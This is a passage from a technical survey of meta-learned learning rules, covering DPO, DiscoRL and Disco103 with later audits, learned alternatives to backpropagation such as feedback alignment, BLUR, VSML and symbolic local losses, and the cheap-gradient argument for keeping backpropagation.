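A learned rule of this kind is as hard to interpret as a learned optimiser. Lu, Kuba and colleagues, in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), made the problem easier by learning only one part of PPO, the penalty on large policy changes. The agent maximises the average of r·A − f(r, A), where r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, A is the advantage, rescaled so that 1 is one standard deviation above average, and f is the penalty. An earlier theory guarantees steady improvement for exact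 updates if f is never negative and both f and its slope are zero at r = 1. Lu and colleagues built these conditions into the network that computes f.

The network was trained with evolution strategies on one simulated robot, a four-legged "ant", starting close to PPO's penalty. The resulting rule beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots without retuning. A network that started from scratch learned part of PPO's limit without being given it, but performed much worse than the one that started near PPO.

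Lu and colleagues then plotted the learned penalty, identified two consistent features and wrote a formula that reproduces them:

```
A ≥ 0:   f = max(0, x − 2·tanh(x/2)),        x = (r − 1)·A
A < 0:   f = max(0, x − 0.6·tanh(x/0.6)),    x = A·log r
```

The function tanh is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1. The resulting algorithm is Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). The slope of the objective with respect to r shows how hard each rule pushes an action's probability up or down. For PPO with its common limit of 0.2:

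| Advantage A | Ratio r | Push under PPO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

PPO stops pushing an action's probability up or down once it has changed by 20%. DPO keeps raising the probability of a good action, but more and more slowly, especially when the advantage is extreme, since extreme advantages are often errors in the value prediction. It also pulls the probability of a bad action back up if it has fallen too far. At an advantage of −1, the downward and upward pushes balance when the probability is about 0.56 times its old value. Agents therefore keep trying actions that look poor at first.

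DPO matched the learned network and beat PPO on most of the robot tasks, using settings chosen for PPO. Lu and colleagues warn that the network may have overfitted details of one PPO implementation, because it started near PPO and trained inside that code. Like Lion, DPO shows that a search result can become a formula short enough for people to analyse and adopt.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, returned to learning the whole rule, with far more computation. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* they describe DiscoRL, whose rule is a network called the meta-network. The released version has 754,778 parameters, according to the notes to a PyTorch port by Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*. Meta-training repeats four steps:

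1. Hundreds of agents play different games. Besides a policy, each agent's network outputs predictions with no assigned meaning, 600 numbers in the released version.
2. The meta-network takes the rewards and the agent's outputs and returns targets for the policy and the predictions.
3. A loss measures how far the outputs are from these targets. Backpropagation computes its gradient for every weight of the agent, and an ordinary optimiser changes the weights.
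4. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents play and differentiates through their updates to get a meta-gradient for the meta-network.

DiscoRL therefore uses backpropagation in both loops. The meta-network changes the targets for the agent's outputs, but it does not assign credit to the weights inside the agent or replace Adam. Some targets are still hand-designed. The released agents make an ordinary value prediction, with targets from an older method called Retrace. Step 4 takes so much memory that the team used the mixed-mode differentiation of Kemaev and colleagues.

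The team produced two main rules, named after the number of environments in their meta-training:

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | New environments in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels), DMLab-30 (three-dimensional tasks), Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) |

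DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods on several benchmarks, according to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues. Disco57's Atari results measure how well the rule fits its training games, although the agents started from scratch. The new environments are a better test of meta-generalisation, and DiscoRL did well there despite very different observations and actions. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in meta-training. Performance improved with the number and variety of training environments, as it had for LPG.

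The unlabelled predictions carried information about events a moderate time ahead. They identified upcoming large rewards and also how undecided the policy would soon be, which an ordinary value prediction does not include.

Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of play, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*.

### Disco103 with small agents

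Gaspard tested Disco103 under conditions far from those of its discovery. The agents had two small layers instead of a large convolutional network, received short lists of numbers instead of images, and played for 4 million steps. The agents in DiscoRL's meta-training had lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. The table gives the average final score of five agents:

| Game | Untrained meta-network | Disco103 | DQN |
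|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, which dates from 2015, did better than Disco103 on four of the six games, and on Breakout Disco103's agents barely learned. This suggests that the rule has not replaced hand-made algorithms for small problems. The result is consistent with DiscoRL's benchmark scores, because a rule that works best over long lifetimes can be slow at first. On Qbert, Disco103's score rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million.

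People designed all 103 of DiscoRL's training environments, and more variety seems to help. To increase the supply, Gaspard's main experiment used GREMLIN, which generates games from random neural networks. One network turns the current state and action into the next state, and two others determine the reward, partly by comparing the agent's action with a random strategy. Gaspard kept 16 games on which a variant of DQN had beaten simple patterns of actions, and meta-trained a new rule on them with 225 million steps of play, about 1/150 as many as Disco57 used.

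The resulting rule beat the untrained meta-network on all 26 test games, including the six in the table. It scored below DQN on all six and below Disco103 on five. Its results also varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents scored 271 to 284 and the other two scored 19 and 34. Random games can evidently supply useful experience, but one meta-training run is not enough to tell whether more random games would produce a competitive rule.

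### What Disco103's memory does

The meta-network contains a recurrent network whose state lasts for an agent's whole lifetime. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, September 2026) examines what this memory contributes by interfering with it while keeping the weights of Disco103 fixed. Most of the experiments use toy games. In the main one, Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

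In one experiment, Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant, which changes the rule's inputs but not the best way to play. With the memory intact, agents scored at least 0.8 at every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, that range shrank to 1 to 1,000, so the memory helped with small rewards.

The size of the benefit depends on the game. In a longer version of Catch, the range was three decades with the memory and two without it, and in a simplified Breakout the memory made no difference to the range. The lower end of the six decades is also uncertain, because a separate batch of 12 agents at a multiplier of 0.001, given the same amount of training, averaged only 0.68.

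Luo also moved memories between agents and found that a badly matched memory did much less harm when the rule could revise it. New agents learning with rewards multiplied by 0.001 scored 0.90 if they started with the memory of an agent trained at the same scale. With the memory of an agent trained on rewards multiplied by 1,000, they scored 0.53 if the memory could change during training and 0.02 if Luo kept resetting it to the imported state.

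### Adapting to a changed game

Another of Luo's experiments changed Catch halfway through training, after 87,000 steps, either by reversing the effect of the actions or by moving the reward. Disco103 at first seemed to adapt much better than DQN. But both methods learn partly from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and DQN's buffer held 100,000 steps, so for about 50,000 steps after the change, most of the experience in it came from the old game.

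Luo repeated the test with a DQN buffer of 28,672 steps, to match Disco103's, and again with a full-sized buffer that Luo emptied at the moment of the change. The table shows Disco103's average score after the change minus DQN's:

| Change | DQN with the large buffer | DQN with the matched buffer | DQN with an emptied buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reversed | +0.52 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Reward moved | +0.48 | +0.07 | −0.09 |

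With matched buffers, Disco103 fell behind the baseline when the actions changed and kept only a small lead when the reward moved. Most of its apparent ability to adapt came from discarding old data sooner. As in many optimiser comparisons, much of the gain came from the baseline's settings. Emptying the buffer is a less realistic comparison because it requires knowing when the game has changed.

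The agents also differed in reliability, which the average scores do not show. After the reward moved, all 18 Disco103 agents reached a score of 0.8 at some point, compared with 11 of 18 DQN agents with the matched buffer and 14 with the emptied one. These results come from a very simple game. When Luo tried the full Atari game Pong on a limited budget, none of the 30 Disco103 agents learned to play, so the audit could not test the memory in that game.

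## Learned replacements for the backward pass

DiscoRL, the learned optimisers and the searched architectures all rely on backpropagation to carry errors to the weights. A few groups have searched for other ways to assign credit. The rules they found can train networks on small tasks, sometimes faster than gradient descent at first, but none has yet rivalled backpropagation on a large network.

### The recursion and its parts

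Layer ℓ of a network multiplies the signals yₗ₋₁ from the layer below by its weight matrix Wₗ and applies an activation function σ. Training then computes an error eₗ, the derivative of the loss with respect to zₗ, and changes the weights:

```
forward:    zₗ = Wₗ·yₗ₋₁          yₗ = σ(zₗ)
backward:   eₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ·eₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(zₗ)
update:     Wₗ ← Wₗ − η·eₗ·yₗ₋₁ᵀ
```

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function.

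Suppose a network has two weights in series, no activation function, and half the squared error as its loss. The input is 2, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8, and the target is 1. The hidden signal is 1, the prediction is 0.8, and the output error is −0.2. The backward pass gives the hidden unit an error of 0.8 × −0.2 = −0.16. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, w₂ rises by 0.02 and w₁ by 0.032, which raises the prediction to about 0.87.

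The backward line uses an exact copy of the forward weights, which change at every step. Neuroscientists doubt that a brain could keep such a copy and call this the weight transport problem. The searches differ in which parts of the recursion they replace:

| Method | Error signal for a layer | Weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The error above times Wᵀ and σ′ | Error times input |
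| Feedback alignment | Fixed random numbers B replace Wᵀ | Error times input |
| Evolved backward formulas | A searched formula | Error times input |
| Plasticity with random feedback | Fixed random numbers B replace Wᵀ | A searched sum of local terms |
| Plasticity with learned feedback | Learned connections straight from the output, without σ′ | A classical local rule |
| Learning without labels | A small network at each neuron and separate backward weights | A learned function of the two neurons' states |
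| Bidirectional update rules | A learned rule of the same form as the forward pass | A learned mixture of signals |
| VSML | Messages between small recurrent networks | A change in those networks' memory |
| Symbolic local losses | None from the output | The gradient of a loss for each layer |

### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment, by Lillicrap and colleagues, involves no search and changes only one term, sending errors backwards through fixed random numbers B. In the example, if B is −0.5 instead of 0.8, the hidden error is +0.1, so the first update lowers w₁ by 0.02 when it should raise it.

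If training continues with small steps, w₁ falls below zero and the hidden signal turns negative. This makes w₂ fall until it is negative too. The weights settle at about −1.21 and −0.41, and the prediction is 2 × −1.21 × −0.41 ≈ 1, which is correct. By then w₂ has the same sign as B, so the random feedback points the right way. This alignment of the forward weights with the feedback gives the method its name. Along the way, the prediction dropped to about −0.83, so the error grew before it shrank.

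Feedback alignment learns too slowly in deeper networks. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways*, trained a five-layer network to classify five kinds of handwritten character using 250 images, shown one at a time. Backpropagation reached about 70% accuracy and feedback alignment about 25%, with chance at 20%. A variant that sends the output error directly to every layer learned faster than feedback alignment but still did worse than backpropagation.

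### Evolved backward formulas

Alber, Bello and colleagues (2018), in *Backprop Evolution*, searched for a better formula for the error eₗ and kept the formula for the weight change the same. They used a language like the one Bello and colleagues had used to search for optimisers, whose operands include the weights, random matrices, the forward signals and the errors from the layer above or from the output. Both backpropagation and feedback alignment can be written in this language.

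An evolutionary search mutated the formulas and trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with each one for 20 epochs. Alber and colleagues then reran the best 100 formulas in other conditions. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last column is a very simple formula, backpropagation's error divided by its own overall size:

| Test | Backpropagation | Best evolved formula | Rescaled error |
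|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 20 epochs, SGD | 77.11% | 84.48% | 84.15% |
| Much larger network, 20 epochs, SGD | 73.10% | 88.22% | 87.17% |
| Small network, 100 epochs, SGD | 92.38% | 92.97% | 92.85% |
| Small network, 100 epochs, SGD with momentum | 93.75% | 93.72% | 93.41% |

The gains after 20 epochs are large, but nearly all of them come from rescaling the error. Adam and Muon also rescale the gradient, so the search largely found something that belongs in an optimiser. The baseline's settings were probably also unsuitable, since it did worse on the larger network than on the smaller one. At 100 epochs the advantage under SGD was about half a point, and with momentum it disappeared. The best-formula column also overstates the gains, because it uses a different winning formula for each test.

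This looks like short-horizon bias, so Alber and colleagues repeated the search, training an even smaller network for 100 epochs per formula. The best formula beat backpropagation by 0.8 points with SGD and by 0.1 with momentum. Since the longer horizon did not help much, the better explanation is that the search language contained nothing much better than backpropagation for these networks.

### Plasticity with random feedback

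Neuroscientists call a rule for changing connections a plasticity rule. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum kept the random feedback of feedback alignment and searched for a plasticity rule that makes better use of it. They started with ten candidate terms, each built from quantities available at a connection: the signals and errors of the two neurons and the current weight. The meta-parameters were the terms' coefficients, which all connections shared.

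In each inner run, a new network with random weights learned from 250 images. The outer loop followed the meta-gradient of the loss on other images, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. After about 600 runs, the penalty had pushed all but three coefficients close to zero. With a, b and c for the remaining ones, the rule is:

```
change in Wₗ = −a·eₗ·yₗ₋₁ᵀ + b·eₗ·eₗ₋₁ᵀ + c·( yₗ·yₗ₋₁ᵀ − yₗ·yₗᵀ·Wₗ )
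```

The term with a is the usual one. The term with b multiplies the errors of the two layers. In the example with two weights, the hidden error is B times the output error, so their product is B times the square of the output error and always has the sign of B. Adding it to w₂ moves w₂ towards B directly instead of through w₁. Without the b term, the feedback signals for the two hidden layers of a three-layer network were 77 and 82 degrees away from those of backpropagation, where 90 degrees means unrelated. With it, they were 50 and 28 degrees away.

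The term with c is Oja's rule, from 1982. Like Hebb's older rule, it strengthens a connection when both of its neurons are active, but it also subtracts an amount that grows with the weight. For a single connection without an activation function, y₂ = w·y₁, so the change is proportional to w·(1 − w²), and the weight settles at 1 or −1 instead of growing without limit. In a layer with many neurons, Oja's rule makes the neurons respond to different features of the input. It needs no error signal, and it raised accuracy even though it barely improved the alignment.

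With all ten terms, random feedback came close to backpropagation's 70% on this task. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum point out that the b term only imitates backpropagation, so at best it can make random feedback equally good. Oja's rule has no such limit, and adding it to backpropagation sped up learning in badly initialised networks. The three-term rule also beat feedback alignment when the same network learned all ten MNIST digits from few examples, so it is not tied to the exact tasks used in meta-training. But this test used only a small number of small images, which is far from ordinary training.

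### Plasticity with learned feedback

The outer loop can also learn the feedback connections. In *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity* (2020), Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar sent the right answer, or the error, directly from the output to each learning layer through a meta-learned matrix. This feedback shifts the activity of the layer's neurons, and Oja's rule then updates the weights using the shifted activity. The outer loop also learned the starting weights, a learning rate for every connection and the strength of the feedback in each layer.

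They compared this with a method that learned starting weights in the same way but used gradient descent in its inner loop, much like MAML. In the control, only the last layer could learn. The table shows errors, so lower is better:

| Task | Learned feedback | Gradient descent | Only the last layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sine waves, examples mixed | 0.00051 | 0.00057 | 0.050 |
| Ten sine waves, one after another | 0.0016 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
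| Handwritten characters, one category after another | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Photographs (MiniImageNet), examples mixed | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.2% |

In the second row, the network learns ten functions in sequence. Gradient descent tends to overwrite the earlier functions in this setting, and here it did worse than keeping the features frozen. The learned feedback reduced this interference, and its error was about 40 times smaller. A learned rule can therefore beat gradient descent on a task where gradient descent has a known weakness.

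But each inner run updated only the last two or three layers. It was also short, with 25 examples in the classification tasks, and started from weights that the outer loop had prepared. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum object that this makes it hard to separate the rule's contribution from that of the starting weights. The gradient-based baseline had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but we can learn little from it about training a network from random weights.

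### Learning without labels

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, searched for a rule that learns useful features from unlabelled data. Without labels there is no output error to send backwards, so the rule has to produce its own error signal. Every neuron runs the same small MLP, which takes the neuron's signals and the feedback from the layer above as input. The MLP's output provides the error signal, which travels down through separate backward weights. The change to each connection depends on the MLP outputs of the two neurons it joins.

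The outer loop scored the features by how well a simple linear classifier performed when trained on them with a few labelled examples. Meta-training used networks of two to five layers and small images, at most 16×16 pixels, with the pixels scrambled so that the rule could not memorise what images look like. It took 512 workers about eight days.

With ten labelled examples per category, the learned features beat those of a standard unsupervised method on two image datasets left out of meta-training. They also beat a network trained only on the labelled examples. The rule still worked in networks with 11 layers or with 10,000 units per layer, far beyond the sizes in its meta-training. It could also train networks whose units output only 0 or 1, which are hard to train by gradient descent because the slope σ′ is zero almost everywhere.

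After 30 hours of meta-training on images, the rule improved the classification of film reviews by almost 10% over random features. After 200 hours, it did better on images but poorly on reviews. Metz and colleagues call this meta-overfitting, and the same trade-off later affected learned optimisers. The rule was not entirely local, because part of the weight change makes the neurons in a layer less alike, which requires information from all of them.

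### Bidirectional update rules

Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, replaced both the forward and backward passes. They began by rewriting backpropagation so that each neuron stores two numbers, its signal and its error. The forward pass updates the signal, the backward pass updates the error, and the weight change multiplies the error at one end of a connection by the signal at the other. Fixed tables of zeros and ones determine which number feeds into each update.

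Their method, BLUR, lets the outer loop choose these tables. Each neuron has a short list a of states, and the two passes have the same form:

```
forward:    a ← σ( f·a + η·Σ w·ν·a_below )
backward:   a ← σ( f·a + η·Σ w·μ·a_above )
```

The small matrices ν and μ mix the states, and f controls how much of the old state remains. Two more small matrices determine the weight change. All neurons share these numbers, which Sandler and colleagues call a genome. The right answer enters as a state of the output neurons, 1 for the correct category and −1 for the others, so the inner loop needs no loss function.

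A genome meta-trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 10×10 pixels was then able to train networks on full-size images of digits, letters and clothing. Over the first 50 steps, these networks learned much faster than networks trained by SGD with any of several learning rates. SGD had caught up after about 100 steps, and it continued to improve.

Sandler and colleagues tested whether such a rule is just gradient descent on some hidden loss. If a rule follows the slope of a loss, the effect of one weight on another weight's update must equal the reverse effect. A rule that changes w₁ by w₂ and w₂ by −w₁ fails this test. It moves the weights in a circle, and no loss can keep decreasing all the way around a circle. They measured these effects for all pairs among 204 weights and found clear differences between the two directions, so the learned rule does not descend any loss in the ordinary sense.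 It could still be gradient descent with a different measure of distance.

Training diverged when a genome found on two-layer networks was used on a four-layer network, though a genome found on four-layer networks worked with up to ten layers. The variant that tended to do best, which used ordinary weights in both directions, worked only if the search started from backpropagation's own genome.

### VSML

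Kirsch and Schmidhuber went furthest with Variable Shared Meta Learning (VSML), which has no separate formulas for the forward pass, the backward pass or the weight change. It replaces each weight of a network with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs all share the same roughly 2,400 parameters, but each has its own memory, which stores what the network learns. In a layer from 784 pixels to 10 outputs, the 7,840 LSTMs together store about 257,200 numbers. Kirsch and Schmidhuber had criticised meta-trained recurrent networks for the opposite balance, with many meta-parameters and little room for what the networks learn.

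For each training example, the network goes through these steps:

1. Each pixel's value goes to the ten LSTMs that connect it to the outputs.
2. Each LSTM updates its memory from a forward message, which comes from the layer below, and a backward message, which comes from the layer above.
3. Each output unit combines the forward messages of its LSTMs into a prediction.
4. The program computes the error at the output and feeds it back in as the backward message.

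In a deeper network, the LSTMs in each layer also send messages to those in the layers above and below. The network then learns only by running forwards over more examples, without computing a gradient for the weights.

### Cloning backpropagation

Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested whether such a network could run backpropagation. They reserved two numbers in each LSTM's memory, one for a weight and one for a bias. They then trained the shared parameters to compute the output, pass the error back and update the two numbers as backpropagation does. The targets came from a normal network that learned the same task at the same time.

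The clone learned handwritten digits with an accuracy of 90% without a hidden layer and 87% with one. On pictures of clothing, which it had not seen during cloning, it reached 80% and 76%. Ordinary gradient descent did better. The imitation is never exact, and small errors add up from layer to layer and step to step. With a hidden layer, the loss eventually began to rise. The clone also relied on the program to store the forward signals and feed them back in for the backward pass.

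### A rule learned from scratch

They then dropped the imitation and used evolution strategies to find the shared parameters. In each inner run, the network received 500 digits one at a time, and the outer loop minimised the sum of its prediction errors. Meta-training ran on 128 GPUs for 10,000 steps, with 1,024 perturbed copies per step.

The resulting rule learned digits considerably faster than Adam when Adam also saw one image at a time. It transferred to the clothing pictures without changes, although it finished slightly below gradient descent on them. A standard meta-trained LSTM of similar design overfitted badly. With more varied meta-training, VSML also learned to tell whether a list of random numbers has a positive sum, a task with no resemblance to images. It worked equally well when Kirsch and Schmidhuber shuffled the pixels or changed the image size, so it had not merely memorised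 features of digits.

The rule learns by fast association. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed it two examples of each digit, one straight after the other. It usually got the first wrong but almost always got the second right, with high confidence. Adam still made many mistakes after all 20 images, and raising its learning rate did not help because it then forgot earlier digits.

VSML learns quickly at first, but in a run of 12,000 images its progress flattened after 500, the number the outer loop had prepared it for, and gradient descent overtook it. A convolutional version on CIFAR-10 also started faster than SGD and then slowed. Kirsch and Schmidhuber attribute this to short-horizon bias and suggest resuming inner runs from earlier states, roughly as ELO later did for learned optimisers.

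The computation per weight grows with the square of the LSTM's state size N, so a network with W weights needs on the order of W·N² operations. With N = 16, one LSTM update uses each of the 2,400 shared parameters about once. Every image takes two updates, so each weight needs almost 5,000 multiplications per image, compared with about three in backpropagation for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight change. Each weight also needs about 33 stored numbers.

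Another reason for caution is that the network in the main experiments from scratch had no hidden layer, so the error arrived where the rule needed it. The winning program in AutoML-Zero's largest search had the same structure. The convolutional version had a hidden layer and performed about as well as the version without one on the same datasets. But Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that good rules become harder to find as networks get deeper.

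### Symbolic local losses

In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) searched for learning rules that people can read. Each layer follows the gradient of its own loss, which depends only on nearby quantities. The outer loop searches for local losses that together reduce the global loss.

Each building block is a product of up to four local quantities, summed to give one number. For a layer with input x = (1, 2), weights W = (0.5, −1) and no activation function, the output is y = −1.5. Three of the building blocks are then the squared length of the input, ‖x‖² = 5, y·(Wx) = 2.25, and ‖yᵀW‖² ≈ 2.81. Many classical learning rules are gradients of such terms. For example, if y is held fixed, the gradient of y·(Wx) with respect to W is the output times the input, which is Hebb's rule.

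A program lists all possible products. The most important setting is the degree, which determines the quantities a layer has access to. At degree 1 a layer has access only to its own input, weights and output. At degree 2 it also has access to the next layer's, and at degree 3 a three-layer network has no restrictions. At degree 2 the program lists 24, 40 and 24 products for the three layers. Each layer's loss is a weighted sum of its products, and the weights in this sum are the meta-parameters. The outer loop trains 512 randomly initialised networks with the current losses for up to 500 steps. It then follows the meta-gradient of the global loss, averaged over the 64 networks that did worst.

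The main test was deliberately tiny. Perin and colleagues took only the middle row of pixels from each handwritten digit and flipped its sign at random, so that no linear method could solve the task. The network had layers of 16, 16 and 5 units. They searched on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9:

| How the first layer gets its weights | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71% | 0.77 |
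| Fixed at the principal components of the data | 68% | 0.84 |
| Searched local losses (for all three layers) | 67% | 0.89 |
| Fixed at its random starting weights | 63% | 0.97 |

In every row but the third, backpropagation trains the other two layers. Principal components are the directions in which the data vary most, and a classical local rule can find them without any search. The rule found by search closes half the gap between a frozen first layer and full backpropagation, but a method from the 1980s does slightly better.

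Here are the largest terms of the losses it found, with c for the correct answer, written as a 1 for the right category and 0 for the others:

```
layer 1:  10⁻⁵·( 16.9·‖W₁ᵀy₁‖² − 15.6·y₁·(y₁ + W₁x) − 8.94·‖W₁x‖²
                 − 1.48·y₂·(y₂ + W₂y₁) + … )
layer 2:  10⁻³·( −9.31·c·(W₃y₂) − 7.90·c·y₃ + 1.04·(c·y₃)² )
layer 3:  10⁻²·( −2.50·c·(W₃y₂) − 1.88·c·y₃ )
```

Because y₃ contains the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, −c·y₃ is the standard classification loss. The search rediscovered it for layers 2 and 3, which have access to the output. Layer 1 doesn't have access to the right answer. Its loss mostly rewards strong signals and keeps them from growing too large, and the term with y₂ makes it depend on what layer 2 has learned. Perin and colleagues regard such terms as a possible substitute for the backward pass.

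The pattern was similar on two tasks without labels. When the network had to reproduce its input, the searched losses ended at 1.90, compared with 1.27 for backpropagation and 3.35 with a frozen first layer. Degree 1 was enough for this task, whereas classification needed degree 2. This agrees with a theoretical argument by Baldi and Sadowski that learning from labels in a deep network requires a channel that carries information backwards.

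No layer size appears in the losses, so a rule found on one network can run on another. But when Perin and colleagues doubled the width of the first layer, the result got worse and less stable.

### Why none of them has scaled

Most of these rules did well over the horizon of their search and lost their lead beyond it:

| Rule | Inner run during the search | Compared with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
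| Evolved backward formulas | 20 epochs | Ahead at 20 epochs, about level at 100 |
| BLUR | Up to 50 steps | Ahead at 50 steps, level at about 100 and then behind |
| VSML | 500 images | Ahead at 500 images, behind before 12,000 |
| Symbolic local losses | Up to 500 steps | Behind throughout |

A longer horizon makes the outer loop slower and its meta-gradient less reliable, as it does for learned optimisers. But a learned optimiser starts from a correct gradient and only has to improve the step, whereas these rules must first find which direction to move in. At degree 3, Perin and colleagues' dictionary contained the global loss, so the outer loop could have recovered backpropagation exactly. It didn't, and the degree 3 rules did worse than those of degree 2. BLUR's best variant likewise depended on starting from backpropagation. The outer loops are evidently too weak to find even the known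 solution, so their failure to find a better one is weak evidence that none exists.

Depth makes the search harder because errors in the feedback build up from layer to layer. A single hidden layer was enough to destabilise cloned backpropagation. Neuroscientists' searches for plasticity rules in simulated brain circuits also get harder with size. According to *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, one search over ten small networks took 24 hours on 30 processor cores for one kind of connection and 72 hours for all kinds. Different random starts also gave different rules. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* reports that many different rules can perform the same function, so success on a small task does not identify a rule that will work on a large one.

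*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware. The closest candidate is probably MetaNCA, which Barot, Berenberg and Khajehabdollahi (2026) introduced in *Architecture Generalization with MetaNCA*. A small network updates each weight of a randomly initialised network based on that weight and its neighbours, and after ten rounds the second network can classify images. MetaNCA produced working networks with up to two million weights, including architectures not used in meta-training.

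MetaNCA's rule takes only the weights and some extra memory for each one as input, though, with no access to the data. All its information about digits or photographs therefore comes from meta-training, which used backpropagation and Muon, and a new dataset would require new meta-training. The rule is useful for generating trained networks for a known task, but it does not solve credit assignment.

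These searches also used little computation by the standards of learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues used 512 workers for a total of about 135 worker-months, roughly a thirtieth of VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, though the hardware differs. A far larger search might find rules that last longer. But VeLO is unstable on large models even with correct gradients, which suggests that more computation would not be enough by itself.

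## Whether backpropagation is the bottleneck

The failure of small searches for a learned backward pass is only one piece of evidence on whether backpropagation holds machine learning back. How much each piece proves depends on which of three claims people have in mind:

| Version of the claim | What would have to change | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers use the gradient badly | The update rule, its schedule or the upkeep of the network's units | A rule that trains large networks several times faster from the same gradients |
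| The gradient is the wrong signal | The backward pass, or the quantity it differentiates | An error signal that beats exact backpropagation with equal data and computation, at several model sizes |
| Slow weight change is the wrong process | The split between a long training phase and later use | A system that gains lasting skills from a few examples, without many small weight changes |

Optimiser comparisons give modest support to the complaint that optimisers use gradients badly. Given the same gradients, Muon trains only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

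A 2026 dispute about the last layer of a language model shows what it takes to test whether the gradient is the wrong signal. This layer turns the model's internal signals into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For each internal signal, the backward pass multiplies each score's error by a weight and adds the results, so errors can cancel. Suppose one internal signal feeds three scores with weights of 1, 1 and 0, and the errors are 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The sum is 0, so this signal passes no correction for the two wrong scores to the layers below. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) calls this layer a gradient bottleneck.

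The zero is nevertheless the exact gradient, because raising the internal signal would raise both wrong scores equally, improving one and worsening the other. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) looked for a better feedback method in models with up to 2.26 million weights and did not find one. It proposes that new feedback should leave the model's predictions unchanged and still beat exact backpropagation across learning rates, random seeds, tasks and model sizes, by a margin that grows as the bottleneck becomes more severe. No rival signal has met this demanding standard.

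### The cheap gradient principle

The strongest reason to keep backpropagation is that it needs little computation. Evaluating the product 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 takes three multiplications, with results of 6, 24 and 120. Backpropagation starts from the last step, 24 × 5, where the derivative for the input 5 is 24 and the derivative for the intermediate result 24 is 5. Multiplying that derivative of 5 by 4 gives 20 for the intermediate result 6, and multiplying it by 6 gives 30 for the input 4. Multiplying the 20 by 3 gives 60 for the input 2, and multiplying it by 2 gives 40 for the input 3. The derivatives for all four inputs therefore take four more multiplications.

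The obvious alternative to backpropagation, finite differences, raises one input at a time and evaluates the function again. For a product of four numbers, that takes five evaluations, or 15 multiplications. For a product of 1,000 numbers, backpropagation needs 2,995 multiplications and finite differences need 999,999.

Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky proved in 1984 that if a program evaluates a function in T elementary operations, another program can compute the function and its whole gradient in at most C·T operations (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026). The constant C depends only on the kinds of operation allowed, not on the number of inputs. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common. By contrast, finite differences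 would need a billion and one evaluations for a network with a billion weights, so one training step would take eleven and a half days at a thousand evaluations a second.

Computing the gradient takes a few times as much work as computing the function's value, but it gives one number for every weight rather than a single number. With n weights, the full Hessian has n² entries and takes about n times as much work as the gradient, so the work per entry is about the same.

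The theorem requires a program made of simple steps, so it does not cover a physical measurement or a call to outside software. At the corners of functions such as ReLU, the computed value may not be a derivative. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) always equals t, so its slope is 1, but libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore return 0 for the whole expression at t = 0. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, later work proved that SGD still converges with such outputs. The theorem also shows only that the gradient takes little computation. Another training signal could need more computation and still be the better choice if it were much more useful per step.

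### Noise in gradient-free updates

Evolution strategies (ES), which many outer loops use on φ, can also train a model's own weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the resulting update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For d weights, N copies and a step size α, the two parts have typical lengths of:

```
along the gradient:   α
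sideways:             α·√((d − 1)/N)
```

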